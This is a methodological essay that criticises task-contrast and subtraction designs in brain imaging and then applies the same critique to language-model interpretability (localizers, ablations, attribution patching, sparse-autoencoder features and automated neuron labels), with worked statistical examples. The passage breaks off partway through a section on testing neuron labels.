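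Context can include what people saw before the scan. Friston and Price report that a region in the right inferior temporal cortex responded more to degraded pictures of faces than to pictures of objects only when activity in a parietal region was high. The experimenters had altered the parietal activity by showing people the pictures before some of the scans. If this result is typical, a region's P(active | process engaged) varies with context.

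### Conjunction and parametric designs

In a conjunction design, researchers look for a difference that two or more pairs of tasks have in common. Price, Moore and Friston (1997) used this approach in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* to study how people retrieve the names of things. Each pair needs one task that involves retrieving a name and one that doesn't. The tasks in a pair may differ in other ways, as long as those differences are not the same in every pair. This makes control tasks easier to find.

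A conjunction doesn't remove unwanted differences that the pairs share. Suppose one pair compares naming objects with saying "yes" to them, and another compares naming colours with saying "yes" to shapes. In both pairs, the naming task adds name retrieval, but it also makes people say a variety of words instead of repeating one. The conjunction can't show which of these activated a region.

Conjunctions also differ in their criteria. The version that Friston and Price describe in their 2011 review requires the pairs to show activity in the same place without an interaction. A region where B adds 3 in one pair and 7 in the other should therefore fail. But in a small or noisy study, the interaction may not reach significance, and the region will pass.

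*On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent network* used a looser version to compare nine tasks, including mental arithmetic, mental rotation and a test of understanding other people's beliefs. It found a network that the tasks appeared to share and linked it to the mental effort they all require. The combined threshold was p < 0.0001, but each task had to reach only the ninth root of that, or about p < 0.36. A voxel that responded strongly in eight tasks and not at all in the ninth would still pass about a third of the time. The analysis is therefore better evidence that many of the tasks activate these regions than that all nine do.

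In a parametric design, researchers vary the amount of something instead of adding or removing it. Price describes a 1991 study that varied the rate at which people heard words. Activity in most of the superior temporal cortex depended on the rate, but activity in the left posterior part did not. A single subtraction of silence from speech might have shown both areas as active without revealing this difference.

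Parametric designs assume that only the amount of processing changes, not the kind. In one of Friston's examples, words appeared on a screen for between 150 and 750 milliseconds. Activity in the extrastriate cortex rose with duration, but by less and less. The region may have adapted to words that stayed on screen longer, or people may have paid extra attention to the briefest ones. The anterior cingulate was most active at the shortest durations, which Friston takes as support for the attention explanation. If that explanation is right, changing the duration also changed what people were doing.

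### Choosing a control requires a theory

To choose a control task, researchers need to know which processes each task involves. Van Orden and Paap (1997), in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, argue that this makes subtraction circular:

1. A subtraction isolates a mental component only if the two tasks differ in that component alone.
2. Knowing that they do requires a true theory of the mind's components and of how each task uses them.
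3. The resulting image therefore can't be evidence that the component exists, because the researchers had to assume it in order to interpret the image.

They also object that subtraction requires separate components that pass information in only one direction. A commentary by the radio station WVAS (2012) illustrates this with rhyme judgments. To isolate the judgment, researchers might take brain activity while people judge whether words rhyme and subtract activity while they just hear words. But people hear a sound more easily when they expect it, so listening for a rhyme may change how they hear the words.

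The objection is right that a subtraction alone cannot identify a task's mental components. Two tasks will almost always produce some difference, and researchers use their theory to name it. However, a theory used to design an experiment can still turn out to be wrong. On the classic view, for instance, the left planum temporale, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, was specialised for language. Price reports that early scans found similar responses there to speech and to tones. Researchers needed a theory of what speech involves to choose tones as a control, but that theory did not guarantee the result.

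Evidence from brain damage can also support a proposed component without relying on subtraction. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* studied JB, a patient with a selective impairment of short-term memory for the sounds of words. It concluded that subtraction works for this kind of memory, because both JB's abilities and JB's brain showed that the processes were separate. The paper acknowledges that other abilities, such as processing meaning, may not divide so neatly. The objection also applies to factorial designs, because researchers still have to choose the factors, and they disagree about what the basic mental processes are.

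In practice, researchers try to rule out the most likely alternatives. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to a related imaging method, describes a target task and a control task that have similar inputs and responses to each other, and says that using several different controls gives more confidence in the result.

Matching the inputs can be easy. Heit reviews four studies that compared deductive reasoning with inductive reasoning, which draws probable conclusions. Three gave people the same arguments in both conditions and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity for the two kinds of reasoning. Using the same arguments rules out differences in the materials, but one question may still be harder than the other.

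### Rest as a baseline

Many studies use rest as the control, which *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* describes as the usual design. Subtracting rest from a task leaves the combined activity from everything the task requires, including seeing the stimuli, paying attention and pressing a button.

People are also mentally active during rest. Price cites studies in which the planum temporale was active when people imagined someone's voice, and during the silence after familiar music, even though nobody had asked them to remember it. If a volunteer has a tune in their head during the rest period, the baseline for that region rises, and subtracting it makes the response to real sounds look smaller.

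Some regions, including the posterior cingulate and parts of the medial frontal cortex, are often more active during rest than during demanding tasks. Suppose a region's signal is 12 at rest, 10 while people judge whether numbers are odd or even, and 12 while they recall a holiday. Subtracting rest from recall gives 0, so the region appears to play no part in memory. If we subtract the number task instead, the difference is 2 and the region appears to be involved, although its signal during recall has not changed. This second result does not prove that the region serves memory, since the number task may have lowered the signal by interrupting daydreaming.

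### How the control changes apparent selectivity

These choices affect the activation rates in Bayes' theorem. Imagine a region that responds to mental effort of any kind and has no special link to language. It is active in 40 percent of comparisons with rest and in 10 percent of comparisons with an equally demanding task. Now suppose that 80 percent of the language comparisons in a database use rest as the control, but only 20 percent of the others do:

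P(active | language) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(active | other) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

The likelihood ratio is 2.1, close to the 2.3 that Poldrack found for Broca's area. The similarity does not show that Poldrack's figure is an artefact, but to rule that out we would need to know which controls the BrainMap studies used.

A control can also hide selectivity. Suppose a different region responds to language. It is active in 30 percent of language comparisons if the control task involves no language, in 10 percent if people also process words in the control task, and in 10 percent of non-language comparisons. If none of the controls in the language comparisons involve language, the likelihood ratio is 3. It falls to 2 if half of them involve words, and to 1 if they all do, so that activity in the region appears to carry no information about language. Controls that involve words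 may help explain why Broca's area was active in only 19 percent of BrainMap's language comparisons.

The same thing can happen in studies of differences between people. In a go/no-go task, people press a button for some signals and hold back for others, and researchers often subtract the "go" trials to isolate inhibition. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* argues that this can remove the process that matters most, namely how efficiently people gather the information they need to decide. In one study, estimates of this efficiency from the two kinds of trial had a correlation of 0.73, which means they shared about half of their variation between people. The other half may still include something specific to inhibition, but subtraction would discard much of what the two kinds of trial share.

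Adding more studies with the same controls would make all these estimates more precise without correcting them. Researchers could instead compare only studies with similar controls, though this would leave them with fewer studies and a less certain likelihood ratio.

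## Task contrasts applied to language models

After running a task contrast on a language model, researchers can ablate the units that the contrast identified and see what the model can no longer do. Several groups have used contrasts from brain imaging in this way to look for parts of language models that specialise in language, arithmetic or reasoning. But a poorly matched control condition can still mislead them, just as it misleads brain imagers.

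### A localizer for language

Neuroscientists often find a person's language areas with a localizer, a standard contrast that picks out the voxels that respond most to one kind of task. They compare activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this contrast on 18 language models:

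1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, taken from the materials used with human volunteers.
2. They recorded the activation of every unit, meaning each number in the output of each layer. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units.
3. They calculated a t-value for each unit with Welch's t-test.
4. They kept the 1 percent of units with the highest t-values and called them the model's language network.
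5. In ten of the models, they ablated these units and measured the damage. For comparison, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest.

The t-value compares the size of a unit's activations in the two conditions:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each condition. A unit gets a high t-value if it responds more to sentences and does so consistently.

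Ablating the language units did a lot of damage. One test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Average accuracy across the ten models fell from 83 to 59 percent (chance is 50 percent). Ablating random units lowered it only to 81 percent. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but one of them mostly repeated the word "fool" after its language units were ablated.

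The localized units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code. AlKhamissi and colleagues then used the units to predict the brain activity of people reading sentences. Small sets of language units predicted it better than random sets did, but the full 1 percent was not reliably better than random units in either of two datasets. The group of units that did the most damage when ablated was therefore not especially brain-like.

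The control condition differs from the target in more than language. Models usually split non-words into several tokens, so the researchers cut every input to 12 tokens to keep lengths similar and used only the last token's activations. The contrast therefore compares a token at or near the end of a sentence with one that is often a fragment partway through a string of non-words. A unit that responds to complete, familiar words could pass this test without doing anything more specific to language.

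The ablations also can't show that the units serve only language. People with damage to their language areas often keep most of their ability to reason and do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such separation, because a model that can't understand sentences fails every task that uses them.

### Could a few extreme units explain the damage?

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the damage. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and models depend on them so heavily that even rounding their values can ruin performance. If the localizer selected a few of these outliers, ablating them would severely impair the model whatever their role. Setting units to zero adds to the problem. Activations are rarely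 zero in normal use, so later layers may fail simply because their input is so unusual.

Hanna and colleagues also criticise an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) for not checking whether its ablations harmed language more than other abilities. The same criticism applies to the language localizer.

The outlier objection is weaker against a t-test than against a simple difference in activation. If all of a unit's activations were 20 times as large, its standard deviations and the difference between its means would grow by the same factor, so its t-value would not change. A t-test therefore selects an outlier only if it reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words. Still, one or two such units might be enough to cripple a model, and a random 1 percent of units would usually not include them. In one small model, Gemma-2B, ablating random units lowered the average score on three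 language tests from 70 to 60 percent, a far larger drop than in any other model. Perhaps some of those random draws included an outlier.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They ran a localizer for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Each localizer compared 1,000 grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions of them. When the team split the sentence pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half, the two sets of selected units overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the phenomenon.

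They then took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". If outliers always had high t-values, the two halves would still have shared many selected units. They shared 1.03 percent, almost exactly the 1 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that the t-test does not select outliers regardless of the contrast, though some outliers may respond to grammar.

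Kryvosheieva and colleagues' ablation results are less conclusive. Setting the units selected for a phenomenon to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The loss was 20.9 points in one model and 0.8 in another. When they replaced the activations with an average value instead of zero, the losses were 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so most of the difference disappeared. This was a limited check on zero-ablation, because they used a single average over all the units in a model, and in most models that average was close to zero.

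The study's main finding was that units for different types of grammatical agreement, such as a plural subject taking a plural verb, overlapped with each other by 15 to 23 percent, but with units for other grammatical phenomena by only 6 to 8 percent. The pattern was similar in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

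However, the agreement units also overlapped by 13 percent with units that responded when the team replaced a noun or verb but kept the sentence grammatical. The units for some types of agreement overlapped with each other only slightly more. Part of the shared response may therefore be to unexpected words rather than to broken agreement.

### Localizers for arithmetic and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted localizers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder, so they compared 100 hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, using numbers up to 20. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared 10 stories about someone with a false belief with 10 stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

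They reported specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and specialised theory-of-mind units in four. Ablating the reasoning units reduced mathematics accuracy most clearly in Phi-3.5-Mini, from 40 to 32 percent on a four-option test, while ablating random units did not reduce it. The loss was 14 points on the easiest problems and less than 5 on the hardest, the opposite of what would be expected if the units dealt with mental effort. However, the intact model was already fairly close to guessing on the hardest problems. At least three of the ten models scored below 30 percent before ablation, so they had little accuracy to lose.

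With so few stories, the theory-of-mind localizer is also vulnerable to noise. It always selects 1 percent of the units, whether or not any of them respond to beliefs. With ten stories in each condition, a unit that does not distinguish the conditions has about a 1 percent chance of a t-value above 2.6. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,310 would exceed that value by chance alone, which is as many as the localizer selects.

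In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested both localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They set three groups of units to zero in turn: the most active 1 percent according to the localizer, the least active 1 percent, and a random 1 percent, drawn 15 times. They then gave the models three tests of theory of mind and three of mathematics.

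Ablating the most active units did not reliably hurt performance more than ablating the other groups. On one mathematics test, MATH, ablating the least active units hurt performance significantly more than ablating either the most active or the random ones. If "least active" means lowest in the localizer's ranking, these units responded more to easy sums than to hard ones, so they may still have been involved in arithmetic. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that the contrast selected only some of the arithmetic units, and the less important ones.

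The second result is harder to reconcile with the localizers' labels. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units selected for hard arithmetic lowered accuracy more than ablating those selected for theory of mind, the opposite of what researchers would have predicted from the labels. The arithmetic units may contribute to following any complicated prompt, or the theory-of-mind units may be mostly noise.

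Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied materials, such as multiplication, logic puzzles and a larger set of stories. They also suggest examining activations inside each layer as well as its output.

### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports much clearer specialisation. The study tested six models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "86 + 15 =" (101) is paired with "86 + 16 =" (102).

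They did not choose neurons by their activity alone. Attribution patching gives each neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose neuron A's activation is 5 on the original and 2 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.01. Neuron B's activations are 1.5 and 1, and its gradient is 0.4. A localizer based on the difference in activation would rank A higher (3 against 0.5). Attribution patching multiplies that difference by the gradient, so it ranks B higher (0.2 against 0.03) because the model's answer depends more on B.

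The score estimates the effect of activation patching with the alternative problem, but it takes only a few runs of the model per pair instead of one per neuron. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means that two tasks shared about 23 percent of their neurons within a domain and about 6 percent across domains. Both figures are far above chance, since two random sets of this size would share about 0.1 percent.

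To test whether the neurons mattered, the team selected them on one task and ablated them during another, replacing each activation with the value it would have on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
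|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so theory of mind remains the weakest case even with this method. In the language case, the models made more errors in grammar and word form but could still do most of the reasoning tasks, even though these were written in words. The earlier localizer could not provide this evidence.

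Tasks in the same domain also use similar vocabulary, which might make them share neurons. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, older model that handles the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. The team also measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, using four different measures. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than this similarity predicted, but the effect was much smaller with the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

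These checks compare the questions but not the form of the answers. The team scored neurons at the last token before the answer, and nearly all the arithmetic tasks have numerical answers. A neuron that makes the model produce a number would help with those tasks without doing any arithmetic. This could explain some, but probably not all, of the overlap within formal reasoning, because that domain also includes logic problems answered in words.

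### Why the studies disagree

Nobody has changed one part of the method at a time, but the studies include enough checks to rule out some explanations.

| Study | What the contrast compares | Examples | How units are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Sentences and non-words; hard and easy sums; beliefs and photographs | 240, 100 or 10 per condition | Difference in activation, top 1% of layer outputs |
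| Jamaa and colleagues | Hard and easy sums; beliefs and photographs | 10 stories per condition for theory of mind | Difference in activation, top 1% of layer outputs |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence | 1,000 pairs per phenomenon | Difference in activation, top 1% of layer outputs |
| Han and colleagues | Two versions of a problem with different answers | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task | Estimated effect on the answer, top 0.1% of neurons inside layers |

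The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason, because four of Han's six were also among Jamaa's. The type of ablation is also unlikely to be the main reason, because Han's team found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment in one model by setting neurons to zero. Ablating formal reasoning neurons this way lowered accuracy by 6.2 points within the domain and 0.7 outside it. These losses were smaller than before.

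The overlap depends on how many neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. The ratio between the two fell from 4.3 to 1.4, which suggests that specialisation is concentrated in the most influential neurons. But in the one model where they ablated the top 1 percent, performance still fell by 29.0 points within domains and 6.2 across them, so the cutoff alone does not explain Jamaa's results.

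Hanna and colleagues applied a related method to five models and found little separation between language tasks and other tasks. They too used matched inputs and estimated effects on the answer. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that could reproduce at least 85 percent of the model's performance on its own. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming plurals, and 0.11 for a language task and one involving reasoning, tracking objects or recalling facts. The separation may have been small because a circuit has to include everything its task needs, and much of this is common to many tasks.

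Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division between the two groups of tasks when they ran one task using another's circuit. Circuits for language tasks recovered a median of 11 percent of the model's performance on other language tasks. Between the groups, the median was 1 percent in one direction and 5 percent in the other. Counting the parts that circuits share can therefore miss similarities in what those parts do.

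Three remaining differences may explain Han's clearer results: many closely matched pairs, scores based on each unit's effect on the answer, and the use of neurons inside the layers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had only the first. Their units were consistent across sets of sentences, but ablating them had small and uneven effects. Well-matched examples probably make the selection more reliable, while scoring units by their effect makes it more likely that the selected units matter. The comparison is only suggestive, because their models were smaller and their tasks narrower.

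### Looking for reasoning features

Researchers also use contrasts to search for features, the directions in activation space that sparse autoencoders find. Some have compared text containing step-by-step reasoning with other text and called the features that respond more to the reasoning text "reasoning features". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features actually represent reasoning.

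They require a reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to not respond to phrases like "let us consider" when no reasoning is present, and to stay active when the wording of the reasoning changes.

For the first requirement, they used two kinds of reasoning texts, worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and reasoned answers to general questions, with ordinary web text as the control. They took each feature's highest activation in every text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning and control texts divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 configurations (a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts). In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large effect.

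To test the second requirement, they found the words on which each feature was most active and inserted some of them into ordinary text. In one version, they added three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or replaced existing words with them. In others, they inserted short phrases or included the words that usually came before the tokens. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, depending on the configuration.

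That range includes effects as small as a d of 0.2, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any type of insertion. Both choices raise the percentages. If only large effects (d of at least 0.8) are counted, the range in the main experiments is 23 to 66 percent. Many of the features therefore respond strongly to a few words, though fewer than the headline range suggests.

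For each feature that passed, the team used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what the feature was detecting and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind matched the proposal but contained no reasoning, and counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second kind was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind, then gave a final verdict based on all the evidence.

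None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". They activated on text that used these patterns without reasoning, but not on reasoning that lacked them.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses. Suppose that reasoning text produces a signal of 1 in the direction for a common word such as "wait", and a signal of 0.1 in each of 100 other directions that vary with the argument. The two parts have the same total energy, because 100 × 0.1² = 1². If the penalty reduces each signal by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, the word's signal falls to 0.8 and the other 100 signals fall to zero. The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how autoencoders learn, so it shows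 how the problem could arise but doesn't establish that the problem caused the results.

The team also amplified three of the features in one model. None improved the model's scores on two difficult tests, and two made them much worse. On one test, accuracy fell from 38 percent to 14 percent with one feature and to 20 percent with another. These results don't establish what the features represent, because pushing a model's activations too far can disrupt it in many ways.

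The counterexamples show that the features can fail, but they don't measure how often the features fail on ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in 60 percent of reasoning texts and 3 percent of other texts. Its activity has a likelihood ratio of 20, which is strong evidence of reasoning, yet a determined search would probably still find three false alarms and three misses. The feature would fail as a representation of reasoning but could still be a useful detector as long as people kept writing in the usual style. The result of zero out of 248 would also be more informative if a feature already known to track reasoning had passed the same tests.

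Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. Their results don't rule out that a feature responds partly to wording and partly to reasoning, or that a model's reasoning is spread over many features or represented in a way that no single direction captures.

### What replaces pure insertion

Brain imagers who subtract one task from another assume pure insertion, meaning that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. Researchers looking for reasoning features similarly assume that reasoning text is ordinary text with reasoning added. If reasoning text also contains more mathematics, formal phrases or words like "wait", the contrast will also pick out features for those. The sentence localizer likewise depends on the assumption that a sentence is a string of non-words with language added.

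Minimal pairs avoid most of these differences, but they usually change the content of a problem without adding or removing a process. For example, a model has to add in both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron with the same activation in both prompts scores zero, however important it is for addition. The method finds neurons that carry the changed information towards the answer, and researchers have to assume that these are the neurons that perform the task.

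That assumption is doubtful in some of Han's logic tasks. In three of the four, the alternative version has the same premises but asks which statement is wrong instead of which is right. Both versions require the same inference, so the highest-scoring neurons may be responding to which question is asked.

Attribution patching also scores neurons one at a time, so it can again miss interactions between them. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either of two neurons is active. Changing one alone makes no difference, so both may get scores near zero, although changing both would make the model fail. Han's ablations tested the combined effect of the selected neurons by replacing them all together, but they could not reveal neurons that the scores had missed.

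Researchers could reduce the confusion between wording and reasoning with a factorial design. They would need reasoning with and without the typical phrases, and other writing with and without them. The original search for reasoning features mainly compared reasoning that contained the phrases with other writing that lacked them, and Ma's insertions and paraphrases supplied examples of the missing combinations. Using all four kinds of text from the start would let researchers choose features by their response to reasoning when the wording is held constant, instead of choosing them by their response to both and testing them afterwards.

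## Labelling a network component from the inputs that activate it

Researchers use task contrasts to find the components that respond to a chosen process. Most features instead get their labels from the inputs that activate them, and language models do most of the labelling.

### From a corpus to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Later projects have adapted their procedure, which has five steps:

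1. Run the model on a large collection of text, called a corpus, and record the neuron's activation on each token.
2. Collect the passages with the strongest activations.
3. Have GPT-4 (or a person) read them and write a short label, such as "days of the week".
4. Give GPT-4 the label and some other passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

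The score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the predicted ones, s:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means no linear relationship. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent of the total, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, adds that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its labels.

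Later projects changed both the examples and the score. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's model Claude to label features from a sparse autoencoder. They tested the labels on passages from the whole range of activation strengths and on random passages. They scored the labels with a Spearman correlation, which applies the formula above to ranks instead of raw activations, so a few extreme values matter less.

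In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (late 2026), a language model reads documents grouped by how strongly they activate a feature and writes a label of up to 20 words. It then uses the label to predict which group each of 50 documents belongs to, and the score is again a Spearman correlation.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model writes each feature's label from examples that activate the feature strongly or weakly, and a second model uses the label to judge whether the feature is active in a passage. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that the second model rates a randomly chosen active passage higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

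Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, lists such labels. For example, it includes a feature of Google's Gemma 3 model that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled "arabic script and symbols".

### What the strongest examples leave out

Scanning people during a known task gives P(active | task), the region's sensitivity, but not how often the region is active during other tasks.

Sorting a corpus by a component's activation shows how often the passages that strongly activate it have certain content, P(content | strongly active). This is precision at the top of the activation range. It leaves out weaker activations, as well as passages that have the same content but don't activate the component.

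Suppose a corpus has 100,000 passages, 1,000 of which are about earthquakes, and a feature is active on 250 passages in the corpus.

| | About earthquakes | Not about earthquakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest activations | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Weaker activations | 180 | 50 | 230 |
| Inactive | 800 | 98,950 | 99,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The label "earthquakes" fits all 20 of the strongest examples, but the feature's precision over all its activations is 80 percent (200/250). Its sensitivity is only 20 percent (200/1,000), so anyone using it to find earthquake passages would miss four out of five. An activation is still strong evidence of an earthquake passage, with a likelihood ratio of about 400, but inactivity lowers the probability only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

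Whether a score reveals the problem depends on how researchers calculate it. Two common scores combine precision and sensitivity directly. F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages that are both active and about earthquakes, divided by the number that are at least one of the two. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, the label gets these scores:

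| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation on 5 top and 5 random passages | 1.00 in about 96% of samples |
| AUROC over the whole corpus | 0.90 |
| Correlation over the whole corpus | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.32 |
| IoU | 0.19 |

The first score is nearly always perfect because five random passages will rarely include any of the 800 that the feature misses. AUROC is high because the label correctly describes 80 percent of the active passages and 99 percent of the inactive ones. The missed passages have little effect because they make up less than 1 percent of the inactive group.

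*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 scores penalise missing and extra labels. It recommends five, including correlation, F1 and IoU. AUROC and testing on a mixture of top-activating and random passages both failed, and the paper advises against relying on either alone. Bills and colleagues therefore used a reasonable formula, correlation, but applied it to an uninformative sample, a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

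### Precision at different strengths

One of the first features that researchers tested across its whole range responds to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found it in a small model with a single layer. To decide which text counted as Arabic script, they gave each string of text, s, a score:

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

The score is high if the string is much more common in Arabic script than in the whole corpus. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of all tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature. The likelihood ratios below are the odds of Arabic script among activating tokens divided by its odds in the corpus.

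| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

All three ratios are much larger than the 2.3 that Poldrack found for language in Broca's area. But Arabic script is so rare in the corpus that when the feature is barely active, the text is probably not Arabic. A monitor that treated every activation alike would not separate these weak activations from the stronger ones that are better evidence of Arabic.

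The feature also misses some Arabic script. In a set of random examples, it was inactive on all five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic-script feature was active. The feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the script score. For a rare concept and a feature that is simply on or off, the correlation is about the square root of precision × sensitivity. With a precision of 81 percent, this would imply a sensitivity of about 68 percent, but the estimate is rough because the real activations vary in strength.

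Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose features that were easy to check. Even so, their test for another feature, which responds to DNA sequences, missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation. Some of a feature's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the test.

Most concepts have no such test. For more abstract features, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, asked the model Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a label fits the text that activates the feature:

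- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the passage.
- 2: it is loosely related to the activating text, or related to text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

Templeton and colleagues rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than the one in the earlier study. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, and weaker ones less well. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. A "transit infrastructure" feature activated weakly on text that included instructions about which holes to use for mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues are not very worried by such cases, because strong activations affect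 the model's output most. That is a good defence of the label as a description of the feature's main role, but it doesn't help someone who wants to interpret a weak activation.

The team had chosen these four features for their simple interpretations, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude predicted activations from labels significantly better for the features than for the neurons, and the features also scored higher on the rubric.

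Bricken and colleagues had found a similar difference when a member of their team rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The rater saw examples from the whole range of activations, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things look consistent if judged only by their strongest examples.

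Automated judges may mostly reward precision. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied features of a model that predicts protein structures. A protein's sequence records which amino acid is at each position, so the researchers could check exactly how often a feature's activations fell on the amino acids its label named. The judge rated 1 of 111 low-precision features as interpretable, compared with 14 of the other 25. But the judge was largely detecting which amino acid was present. Labels also described the amino acid's surroundings, and for five features that description failed a separate check, though two of the five had too few examples to be sure.

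### Labels that are too broad

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the 1,700 neuron labels with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put them in sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron was active. The team also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text matched the label.

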